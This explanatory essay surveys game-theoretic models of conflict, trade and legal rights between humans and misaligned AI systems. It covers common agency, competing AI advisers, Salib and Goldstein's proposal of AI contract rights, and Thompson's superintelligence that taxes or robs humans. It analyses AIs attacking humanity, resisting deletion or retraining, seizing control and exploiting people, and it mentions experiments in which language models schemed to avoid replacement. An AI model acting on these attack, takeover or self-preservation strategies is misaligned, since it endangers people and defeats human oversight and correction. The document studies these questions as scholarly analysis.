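So far the AI has worked without reward, but one with goals of its own might work for people only in return for something, perhaps computing power. In two 1986 papers, *Common Agency* and *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out a model, later applied to AI, of one agent working for several principals. Each principal offers the agent rewards independently, and the agent does whatever benefits it most overall.

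In the menu-auction version, everyone can see what the agent does, and each principal names a payment for every action. For example, two companies might want the same AI to carry out different plans, and the AI's payoff depends only on how much they pay it.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first company | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Value to the second company | 0 | 8 | 6 |
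| First company's offer | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Second company's offer | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| What the AI would earn | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The AI earns 5 from any plan and picks the compromise, which has the highest total value, 13. The first company keeps 7 − 2 = 5 and the second keeps 6 − 3 = 3. Neither could keep more by changing its offers, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The offers lead to the efficient plan because they follow the companies' real values, so each company would keep the same amount under either plan it bids for. Bernheim and Whinston call such offers truthful and prove that an equilibrium in truthful offers always selects the action with the highest total value.

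Other equilibria can be wasteful. If each company bids 8 for its own favourite and nothing for the compromise, the AI may choose plan A, which has a total value of only 10. Neither company can get the compromise chosen alone, because it would have to pay more than 8 for a plan that is worth 7 to one company and 6 to the other.

*Common Agency* covers the harder case in which the principals see results but not what the agent did. Bernheim and Whinston show that competing principals get the efficient action only if they could together get it for the same payment as if they could see what the agent did. This condition holds when the agent doesn't mind risk. If the agent dislikes risk, the principals have to pay it extra for the risk that good work turns out badly, and their independent offers generally lead to an inefficient action.

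An efficient result isn't necessarily good for the humans. In the table, the AI collects 5 of the 13 units because the companies bid against each other. If they had negotiated together, they could have gotten the compromise for almost nothing. The total also leaves out everyone who makes no offer, and the model works only while the AI needs something people can offer it.

### One person advised by several misaligned AIs

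Competition among AIs can also work in people's favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which has her goals. The AIs have information she lacks, and each tries to influence what she does, but only she can act. The model therefore covers AI systems of any intelligence, as long as they only advise.

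Their main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoff functions, plus or minus a constant, is close to the person's. Geometrically, her payoff function lies near the convex hull of the AIs' payoff functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. No single AI's payoff function has to be close to hers, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues describe a doctor whose AI advisers each favour the drugs of the company that sponsors them. In a version with two drugs, each right for half of the patients, the right drug might be worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one 4. Each adviser's payoff is the doctor's payoff plus 4 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug, or minus 4 if she prescribes the rival's. The biases cancel, so the average of the advisers' payoffs equals the doctor's.

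An adviser with no competitor would always recommend its own drug, which gives it 7 + 4 = 11 on average instead of 10 for honest advice. The doctor would get 7. Now suppose two advisers each commit to a way of answering, and the doctor then tests both and uses the better one. If both always recommend their own drug, they are equally useful to her and she picks one, say the first. The second adviser gets 7 − 4 = 3. It would get 10 by switching to honest advice, because the doctor would then choose it, so always recommending their own drugs is not an equilibrium. Any biased adviser can lose the doctor to a slightly less biased rival in the same way, until she gets honest advice and a payoff of 10.

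The general proof uses the same averaging. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by switching to the advice that a perfectly aligned AI would give, so the switch would not raise the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs either. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, this average differs from the person's own payoff by at most a small amount, ε. She therefore loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a person who consults all the AIs at once, provided that an aligned AI could have led her to her best action.

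The two advisers in this example can't both gain by colluding, because the average of their payoffs is the doctor's payoff, which honest advice already maximises. But this protection disappears if they share a bias. Suppose there is also a cheap generic drug that no company sponsors, and both advisers lose 4 whenever the doctor prescribes it. Every weighted average of their payoffs then undervalues the generic, and both may steer her away from it. AI systems trained in similar ways could share more serious biases, such as a preference for advice that gives AI more power. Adding more systems of the same kind would not cancel these out.

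Collina and colleagues tested whether useful averages exist. In one experiment, a language model stood in for the human, scoring 1,000 ethical scenarios under instructions to judge like an ordinary person. They created 100 imperfect copies by having a model reword those instructions. The best weighted average of the copies had an error about 52 percent lower than the best single copy. When they compared 100 such personas with real people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 71 percent. The weights matter, since the simple average of the personas did worse on films than the best single persona.

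They also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Combinations of models with non-negative weights again matched people more closely than the best single model did. In simulations of a simplified adviser game, the user got at least the payoff that the theory predicts.

This is decent evidence that a mix of models can be closer to a person than any one of them. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, which depends on the largest gap over all actions and situations. The experiments measured average squared error, which can be low even when the mix is far off in the rare case that matters most. The guarantee also assumes that the advisers keep behaving as they did when the person tested them, and that she can judge which one serves her best. Both assumptions are doubtful if the advisers are much more intelligent than she is.

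### Whose goals, and does the AI have any?

Every model here starts from a list of principals. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that this list is a source of misalignment, along with badly specified objectives and unequal information. An AI can do its job well and openly and still serve one group at another's expense. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected have the least power to correct the system. LaCroix expects such conflicts to grow as AI systems become more general and reach more people. He concludes that institutions have to keep managing these conflicts because no technical design can settle them.

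The models only partly settle how an AI should weigh people's competing interests. Even adding up everyone's payoffs involves value judgments, because someone has to choose the sum over the worst-off person's payoff, put the payoffs on a common scale, and decide whose demonstrations the AI watches. Critch's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person should start with, and in common agency models a person's influence depends on what they can pay. The mathematics still narrows the choice by showing which institutions would reward people for lying and which deals the losers would break.

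*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) looks at the opposite arrangement, in which one supervising AI assigns tasks to many others. The supervisor can't see everything its subordinates have read or how they reached their answers. Rauba and colleagues recommend the remedies that economists propose for human employees, such as closer monitoring, rewards tied to results and tests that separate reliable agents from those that only appear reliable.

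The two papers disagree about whether AI systems have values or goals of their own. LaCroix holds that an AI has no values of its own and that conflict arises because people can't fully specify its objective. Rauba and colleagues point to experiments in which language models schemed to avoid replacement or pursued goals that nobody had given them. If LaCroix is right, the main conflict is among the humans, and the multi-principal assistance game describes it well. But if AI systems do acquire goals of their own, they also need a reason to follow any rule for combining human wishes.

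## Humans and AI in a prisoner's dilemma, and legal rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein propose giving misaligned AIs private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, so that the AIs gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. Their model covers AIs of what they call moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which can't reliably overpower humanity. They think even some superintelligent AIs might belong in this group, because people could remain useful to them.

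Under current law, an AI system is the property of its developer, who may restrict, retrain or delete it at will. A company has good reason to do this to a misaligned AI, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI can't pursue its own goals independently, because the company owns all of its time and everything it earns. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and if it does, police and courts will support the company.

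### Attack or ignore

In the model, humans and the AI each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining the AI counts as one. Each side's attack aims to disempower the other permanently, because a partial attack invites retaliation. For example, if an AI killed only the executive who tried to shut it down, other humans would soon attack it. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

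| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section with every payoff multiplied by 1000, so attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. Their payoffs total 2000, when peace would have given them a total of 6000.

Four assumptions lie behind these numbers:

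- A successful attacker gains the resources that the loser would have used, so it gets more than it would in peace.
- Attacks destroy value, so a one-sided attack leaves 5000 in total instead of 6000.
- Offence has the advantage over defence, so a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.
- Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack does.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the situation could instead be an assurance game or a game of chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy, but doesn't show that humans and AIs would be in one.

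Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help. It already expects humans to delete it if they can, so a fine or a ban can't make its prospects any worse. Rights could help because they improve what the AI can expect from peace.

### A right not to be deleted

The simplest right would forbid humans to delete a misaligned AI or change its goals, but humans could still make it work almost entirely for them. Exploiting the AI in this way becomes their uncooperative option, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

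| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Humans exploit the AI | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Exploiting the AI is the dominant strategy for humans. The AI then gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so it obeys. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, and both sides do better than in the original game. But humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5000 by attacking them.

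The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Let T be the payoff from a one-sided attack, R the payoff from peace and P the payoff from mutual attack. The right transfers an amount t from humans to an AI that obeys, so the AI gets t and humans get T − t. The AI obeys an exploiter only if t is greater than P. Humans prefer exploiting an obedient AI to ignoring it only if T − t is greater than R. This second condition matters because an AI that expected humans to ignore it would attack. A suitable transfer must satisfy

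P < t < T − R,

which is possible only if T > R + P.

With the original payoffs, 5000 is greater than 3000 + 1000, so any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works (the table uses 1500). If a one-sided attack is worth only 3999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the transfer would have to be both more than 1000 and less than 999, so no right of this kind can produce a safe equilibrium. Surprisingly, the right works better when attacking is more profitable, because humans then have more to share.

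This derivation assumes that humans lose one unit for every unit the AI gains. Some protections might take less from humans. Storing a retired model, for example, costs little. If humans lost only half a unit for each unit the AI gained, the condition would become T > R + P/2, the threshold would fall to 3500, and the game with 3999 would have a solution. However, an AI that cares about results rather than survival would gain little from being stored.

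Humans may also break their promise. The right takes something from them, so they gain more by repealing a more generous right. An AI that expects repeal expects to return to the original prisoner's dilemma, which gives it a reason to attack first. Humans also have a reason to attack preventively if they expect the AI to become more powerful than they are.

### Trade instead of a treaty

A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be unenforceable. If either side broke it and won, no one would be left to bring a suit, and there might be no court to hear it. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, a company could give an AI some computing power to use as it likes, in return for the design of a vaccine.

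Without enforcement, each sale is itself a prisoner's dilemma. The seller gains by keeping the goods and the buyer by keeping the money. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the payoffs are those of the attack matrix divided by 1000, so an honest exchange brings each side 3. A court changes this by making whichever side cheats pay what it owes, though both sides lose something in the lawsuit.

| | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
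|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both sides now do best by keeping their word. A payoff of 3 is tiny compared with the 5000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and can attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5001. The choice between trading indefinitely and attacking then looks like this:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
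|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

The right to make contracts lets humans and AIs share gains from trade, unlike a right not to be deleted. Humans benefit from every trade, so they have less reason to later repeal the right to make contracts.

Contract rights would be of little use to an AI without property rights and the right to sue for deliberate harm. Its owner could otherwise confiscate whatever it earned, and people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein compare the lack of these rights to conditions under the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans from someone in its prisons, and they grew reluctant to deal with the Portuguese at all.

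They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is more convincing because chance decided who could trade. But it measured the attitudes of human voters, and the model also depends on trade restraining an AI that responds only to payoffs.

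### When an attack ends the game

A successful attack leaves no one to retaliate, unlike a defection in the ordinary repeated game. The attacker loses only future trade, so peace depends on how much that trade is worth.

The figure of 1,667 trades depends on Salib and Goldstein's assumption that the payoff from an attack replaces everything the attacker earned from earlier trades. In practice, an AI could keep the money and computing power it had bought or earned. After 1,667 trades, it would have 5001 and could get another 5000 by attacking. Past trade might have built trust, but the AI would lose only the gains from future trade if it attacked.

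A smaller model in the paper's appendix makes the same assumption. The two sides play three rounds, and each gets 4 per round if both honour their contracts. If only one side attacks, it gets 10 and the game ends. If both attack, each gets 2. Honouring every contract yields 12, which beats the 10 from attacking. But if an attacker could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Both sides would then plan to attack in the last round, which would remove their reason to cooperate in the earlier ones. According to the main text, though, cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

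They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That isn't always true, because a stream of discounted payments has a maximum value. However long trade continues, a payoff of 3 per trade is worth at most 3/(1 − δ), which is 300 when the discount factor δ is 0.99. The maximum reaches 5000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. How much patience this requires depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, it means a discount factor of about 0.80 a year, which doesn't require unusual patience, but with one trade a year, almost no player would be patient enough.

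The matrix with trade is too pessimistic in another respect, because it counts only income from trade. Two sides at peace would presumably also keep the 3000 each that they got from ignoring each other. Future trade then has to be worth only another 2000 to each side. If it brings v per period, starting now, peace requires

v/(1 − δ) ≥ 2000.

| Discount factor per period | Trade needed per period |
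|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1000 |
| 0.9 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 2 |

Both sides have to keep meeting this condition. If the AI gradually learns to do without human labour, future trade could become worth less than 2000 to it even though past trade made both sides rich.

### Peace still requires trust

Even if trade is valuable enough, mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium. A side that trades while the other attacks gets 0, but would get 1000 by attacking too. Contract rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

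They argue that rational players would still choose peace because it pays much more and is also risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one a player would make if it thought the other side equally likely to do either. Suppose peace is worth C to each side, including all future trade. A player who expects the other to trade with probability q gets Cq on average by trading and 5000q + 1000(1 − q) by attacking. Trading is at least as good when

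q ≥ 1000/(C − 4000).

| Value of peace to each side | Confidence needed to choose trade |
|---|---|
| 5001 | 99.9 percent |
| 6000 | 50 percent |
| 9000 | 20 percent |
| 14000 | 10 percent |

Peace is risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6000. If it is worth barely more than 5000, a 1 percent suspicion that the other side will attack is enough to make a player attack. The appendix describes cooperation as the only risk-dominant equilibrium of the three-round game, but with payoffs of 12, 10, 2 and 0, peace and mutual attack tie, so neither is risk-dominant.

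Economic dependence can also produce an assurance game without new rights, but the dependence has to be mutual. Suppose AI runs so much of the economy that humans would get only 2500 by attacking an AI that left them alone. Peace is worth 3500 to each side and mutual attack 500. If the AI does not depend on humans in the same way and could still get 4500 by attacking them while they left it alone, it would attack whatever they did, and they would do best to attack as well.

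Now suppose the AI also needs people to build and repair its data centres. Peace is worth 4000 to each side, while being the only side to attack is worth 3500 to the AI or 2500 to humans. Peace and mutual attack are now both equilibria. Humans should choose peace if they are at least 25 percent confident that the AI will too, and the AI should choose it if it is at least 50 percent confident that humans will.

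*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies a similar game in which humans either trust the AI or strike first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The result depends on Δ, which is how much more the AI expects to gain from confrontation than from avoiding it. Peace and conflict are both equilibria if Δ is negative, but conflict is the only one if Δ is zero or positive. In the original attack matrix, Δ is 5000 − 3000 = 2000, so future trade worth more than 2000 to the AI would make Δ negative. But according to the paper, an AI that expects humans to attack soon may have more to gain from confrontation. Expecting an attack could therefore offset some of the effect of trade on Δ.

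Mossakowski and Grass also discuss an assurance game but doubt that self-interest is a good enough foundation for peace. They consider a Berge equilibrium, in which each player chooses what is best for the other. Even in the original attack matrix, it is a Berge equilibrium for both sides to ignore each other, because each side gives the other 3000 by ignoring it and 0 by attacking. Such an equilibrium requires each side to know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to help, and be able to detect and respond to betrayal. They conclude that current AI development meets none of these conditions. Contract and property rights might help with the last condition, since they would let an AI sue a human who cheated it.

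Another suggestion by Mossakowski and Grass is a correlated equilibrium, in which both sides follow a shared signal, such as a publicly negotiated constitution, because neither gains by deviating from it. This could help the players of an assurance game settle on peace, and a law granting AI rights might serve as the signal. It can't help in the original prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking whatever the signal is. They also hope that an AI could come to follow moral norms of its own regardless of what it gains. That would change its payoffs directly, but an AI that refused on principle to attack people would already be much less misaligned than the one in the model.

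### Could rights make the AI too powerful?

An AI with property could buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that would win a war may prefer peace, because continued trade may be worth more to it than winning. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. Each side would get 40 percent on average, and both could do better by keeping the peace and dividing the 20 percent that the war would destroy. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, its average share from war would be 72 percent and humans' would be 8 percent. Peace would still save 20 percent, although humans might have to accept a much smaller share.

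They argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to lose these reasons for peace. It would need cheap weapons that could disable humanity before anyone could respond or destroy the resources it wanted. Or it would need unlimited time, energy and computing power, so that it would gain nothing by handing less valuable work to people.

This describes an AI that loses nothing from war or gains nothing from trade, but peace can break down well before either extreme. Suppose the AI's payoff from a one-sided attack rises from 5000 to 8000 while its payoff from peace without trade stays at 3000. To deter an attack, future trade would then have to be worth 5000 to the AI, or 500 per period at a discount factor of 0.9. If trade brought it only 400 per period, it would attack humans who trusted it, even though it would lose valuable trade.

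Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could backfire if they helped a moderately powerful AI grow powerful enough that it no longer needed or feared people. But they think refusing it rights would lead to conflict anyway, so in the worst case rights only postpone the conflict. However, the later war could be much worse for humans, who might have had a chance of winning the earlier one.

Whether granting rights is worth the risk depends on what would happen without them. Suppose that granting rights leads either to lasting peace, with a payoff of 5000 for humans, or to total defeat, with a payoff of 0. If the alternative is certain war, with a payoff of 1000, granting rights is the better choice when peace has more than a 20 percent chance. But if humans and the AI had an even chance of leaving each other alone without rights, the expected payoff from refusing rights would be 0.5 × 3000 +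 0.5 × 1000 = 2000. Peace would then need more than a 40 percent chance for granting rights to be the better choice.

Salib and Goldstein would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. It could also require them to disclose how they use computing power. Penalties can deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would base these penalties on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

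Humans could also make attacks less rewarding for an AI. An off switch could help even if it didn't always work. If it gave an AI attack a 40 percent chance of failing and leaving the AI with 0, a one-sided attack would be worth 3000 to the AI on average, the same as peace without trade. But the switch would restrain only the AI, and humans could use it to attack first. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

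*Against Coercion* (2026) would extend legal personhood to superintelligence and give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and of the computing power it needs to exist. It predicts that this security would keep any single AI from trying to dominate the rest. Salib and Goldstein's model offers little support for this prediction if the AI can overpower humanity, because such an AI could keep both without a legal right to them.

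### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein think AIs should have these rights by the time the first moderately powerful AI appears. People may not recognise that moment in advance, so Salib and Goldstein would rather act too early than too late. They see little danger in giving rights to weaker AIs, which humans could still control.

Acting early could also help build trust. Humans could force a weak AI to work only for them, so choosing to trade with it instead would be a costly signal that they intend to cooperate. If peace is worth 6000 to each side, an AI that is 40 percent confident that humans will cooperate should attack, and one that is 60 percent confident should trade. A record of fair dealing could raise an AI's confidence from 40 to 60 percent.

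However, the rights would do no good until an AI could use them well. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children often agree to bad deals, and current AI systems can be just as easy to exploit. Salib and Goldstein cite a case in which a customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order.

Their main worry about acting early is that society might find it hard to take the rights back, but they expect that people would quickly unite to override the rights if an AI did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. If humans would do this, the rights offer less reassurance to an AI that has done nothing wrong, because it could lose them when a different AI attacks. Making the rights harder to revoke would reassure that AI, but it would also make it harder for humans to correct a mistake.

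## A superintelligence that can take what it wants: trade, taxation or theft

Courts cannot enforce a contract against an AI that can overpower the state behind them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how a misaligned superintelligence would treat people if it gave their welfare no weight. In his example, the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from humans.

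Thompson works through four games. Humans can punish the AI only in the first, and the later games progressively weaken their position.

### When humans can punish theft

The AI moves first and either trades with humans for zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can do nothing or use some of their own resources to impose a sanction. The sanction recovers the zinc and hurts the AI, for example through a fine or a limit on its electricity, computing power or internet access. The AI gets the most from unpunished theft, less from trade and the least from theft that humans punish. Humans do best when it trades.

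Suppose the AI's payoff is 100 from unpunished theft, 5 from trade and −20 from theft that humans sanction. Humans lose 50 if they accept the theft. If they would lose only 30 by imposing a sanction, they will impose it, and the AI trades because it expects this. If they would lose 60 by imposing a sanction, they will accept the theft instead, so the AI steals.

People might therefore tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate crimes that would be too expensive to prevent. But people who expected many more thefts might punish the first one even if doing so left them worse off in the short run. They could gain overall if this convinced the AI that they would punish the rest.

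### When humans can flee to a rival

In the second game, the AI can evade any sanction, but other AIs of equal strength each control their own area. Humans can flee by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI can now also skim, taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay. The game repeats forever, and humans leave for good if the AI ever steals everything.

Thompson ranks the AI's payoffs per period as S > T > s > E, where S is the payoff from stealing, T from skimming, s from what remains after humans have fled, and E from trade. Humans like trade best, followed by being skimmed, living under the rival, and staying to be robbed. The AI never trades, because skimming always has a higher payoff.

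As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the AI weighs a steady income against a larger payoff now and a smaller one in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, it skims if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up today by not stealing, and the denominator is how far its income falls after a theft. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the threshold is 60/90, or two thirds. An AI with δ = 0.9 gets 400 from skimming and 190 from stealing, while one with δ = 0.5 gets 80 and 110.

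The idea that people can discipline a ruler by leaving comes from Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), which describes residents choosing among towns with different taxes and services. Its simple model assumes that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job, and that one town's actions don't affect its neighbours. Few of these assumptions hold for people fleeing a superintelligence. A zinc mine can't move, and a rival's pollution or weapons could reach people wherever they lived.

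Fleeing also has to leave people better off than staying. Suppose humans lose 100 per period to theft and would lose 60 per period under the rival. With a discount factor of 0.9, they lose 1000 by staying and 640 by fleeing, so they would accept a further loss of up to 360 to move. If the rival took just as much, they would gain nothing by leaving. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, but it doesn't follow from the model that such a rival exists.

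### When one AI rules everyone

Humans cannot escape if the rivals collude or one AI is far stronger than the rest. In Thompson's third game, humans have no moves. Each period, the AI trades, steals or taxes. Taxing means taking part of what people make and giving nothing in return. The AI's payoffs rank as before, with T now the payoff from taxing. The payoff after a theft again falls to s, this time because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce.

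The condition for taxing rather than stealing is therefore also δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s), and the same numbers again give a threshold of two thirds. Trade is never an equilibrium, because the AI can always get more by taxing.

Thompson takes this argument from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson wondered why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer a warlord who taxed them heavily to roving bandits who robbed them and moved on. He argued that a "stationary bandit" who controls all theft in an area has an encompassing interest in it, because he loses income when his subjects produce less. He therefore leaves them a reason to work and protects them from other thieves.

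The warlord still takes as much as he can. Suppose people would produce 160 if untaxed, and their output falls in proportion to the tax rate.

| Tax rate | Output | The ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| 25 percent | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| 50 percent | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 75 percent | 40 | 30 | 10 |

A selfish ruler sets the tax at 50 percent, the rate that brings in the most revenue, which is the T of 40 in the example. Stealing everything would bring in 100, made up of the 80 that people had produced and 20 in tools. In the equilibrium that Thompson offers as an alternative to catastrophe, people keep a quarter of what they would have had without the AI.

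The ruler also provides too few public services. At a tax rate of 50 percent, he pays for a service only if it raises output by at least twice its cost. He would build a clinic that cost 10 and raised output by 25, since his share of the increase would be 12.5. He would not build it if it raised output by only 15, even though that is more than it cost.

Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, in which case the AI would be "a rational slave-owner rather than a rational autocrat". A patient owner would give people food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them, and it would avoid torture that reduced their output. Thompson sees this as protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it protects people only to the extent that they are productive. The AI would have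 no reason to look after someone too old or ill to produce more than their care used up, and it would use cruelty whenever that raised output.

#### How patient would the AI be?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass the threshold easily, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on whether it expects to stay in power. Olson observes that an autocrat who doesn't expect to rule for long behaves like a roving bandit. If an AI with δ = 0.9 put its chance of losing control to a newer AI at 30 percent each period, it would value next period's taxes at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of today's, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so it would steal.

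An AI could also be impatient for resources because it can invest them at a high return. If it could turn 100 units of resources today into 160 next period, a unit next period would be worth at most 1/1.6, or about 0.63, of a unit now. It would then seize everything and invest it, even if it valued paperclips made in a million years as much as those made today. A superintelligence could easily be in this position during rapid growth.

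Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) gives a different reason to doubt the theory. Olson treats the ruler much like a profit-maximising business, and the post cites Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who didn't fit that description. A paperclip maximiser might fit it better, since it would have no ideology or grudges to distract it from production, but an AI with more complicated goals might not.

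Thompson suggests that the AI could get people to produce more by limiting its own power, for instance with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. This raises a commitment problem. Olson points out that promises are never fully credible when no judge can overrule the person making them, and no judge could overrule a superintelligence that rules alone.

### When the AI can steal only once

In the last game, the AI has no interest in its victims' future, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc and each gets only one chance to take it. Humans now move first, producing either a large amount of zinc for trade or just enough for their own subsistence. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them.

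If humans have produced only for subsistence, they have nothing to sell yet, so in a trade the AI pays in advance and humans deliver the zinc later. The AI discounts the zinc for the delay. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first, and the numbers follow Thompson's ranking.

| | AI steals | AI trades | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans produce for trade | −50, 100 | 30, 50 | 20, 40 |
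| Humans produce for subsistence | −5, 5 | 30, 50δ | 5, 40 |

If humans produce for trade, the AI steals everything and they get −50. If they produce for subsistence, stealing is hardly worth the AI's time. It does better to pay in advance when 50δ is at least 40, so δ must be at least 0.8. In general, it pays when

δ ≥ I/E,

where I is its payoff from ignoring humans and E its payoff from trade. Humans therefore produce only for subsistence. A patient AI then buys from them on credit, and an impatient one leaves them poor but alone.

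In this game, the AI gains much more from trade than from robbing people who live at subsistence. In the two previous games, it gained more from robbing people than from trade, even after they had fled or lost heart. If that were also true here, the AI would rob people living at subsistence rather than pay them in advance. Credit therefore protects people only if they can make themselves nearly worthless to rob while remaining valuable to trade with.

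#### Bandits in nineteenth-century Africa

The credit game comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007). In the late nineteenth century, armed caravans travelled through west central Africa to collect ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They were often stronger than the villages they visited and could have robbed them. Villagers responded by leaving the rubber and ivory unharvested until a trader had paid. Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders.

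His account also shows that credit didn't protect villages well from traders who wanted slaves, because villagers couldn't hold back their own bodies until someone paid. The travellers rarely mention credit before the middle of the century but often do afterwards, when the trade had shifted from slaves towards goods such as ivory and rubber. In Thompson's credit game, the AI can't force people to work, although Thompson discusses enslavement elsewhere.

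Credit also works less well for people who already own things worth stealing. Leeson shows that if a village's existing wealth is worth W to a thief, and W is more than he would get by staying home, he trades only if his discount factor exceeds W/E. In the example above, a stock worth 45 to the AI would raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. If the stock were worth 50 or more, the AI would steal however patient it was. Villages that held their wealth in livestock or slaves charged peaceful caravans tribute, which helped cover their losses to violent ones but didn't stop the attacks. People today have far more to take, including farmland, power stations and mines.

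Two details of the African trade may not carry over to an AI. Traders usually paid in things that villagers quickly used up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so the traders couldn't seize the payment later. An AI that paid in money or computing power might be able to. The model also gives humans no reason to cheat. They get 30 if they deliver the zinc and 30 − 5δ if they keep the advance and produce nothing, because the AI then takes what little they have. But if making the zinc took effort that was as bad for them as losing 10, they would do better to keep the advance and lose 5δ to the AI. An AI that foresaw this would not pay.

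Thompson's payoffs don't support his description of human welfare as getting worse from each game to the next. Humans get their highest payoff from successful trade on credit, the same as from trade backed by sanctions and much more than under taxation. The payoffs from trade may be too generous, though. Leeson notes that a caravan without competitors could pay villagers barely more than subsistence. Similar terms would reduce the humans' gain from trade in the table from 25 to almost nothing.

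### Would the AI still want what people make?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But his payoffs also build in the condition that the AI wants something people make and can't get it as easily without them.

He defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc faster than people do, but it might gain more by using its computing power to design spacecraft. It would then leave the mining to people.

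*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines how much human work would be worth in an economy where computers can do every valuable job. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power would go to problems that limit growth, such as fusion energy. This supports Thompson's point about opportunity costs. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare the title question to whether people would bother to trade with ants.

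Restrepo also finds that wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and that labour's share of the economy falls toward zero. Human work therefore keeps some value, but cheap computing limits it. If the AI could make a unit of zinc with computing power worth 0.1, a tax of 40 units would be worth only 4 to it. It would then gain by removing the people who pay the tax if it could earn 6 per period from the land and energy they use.

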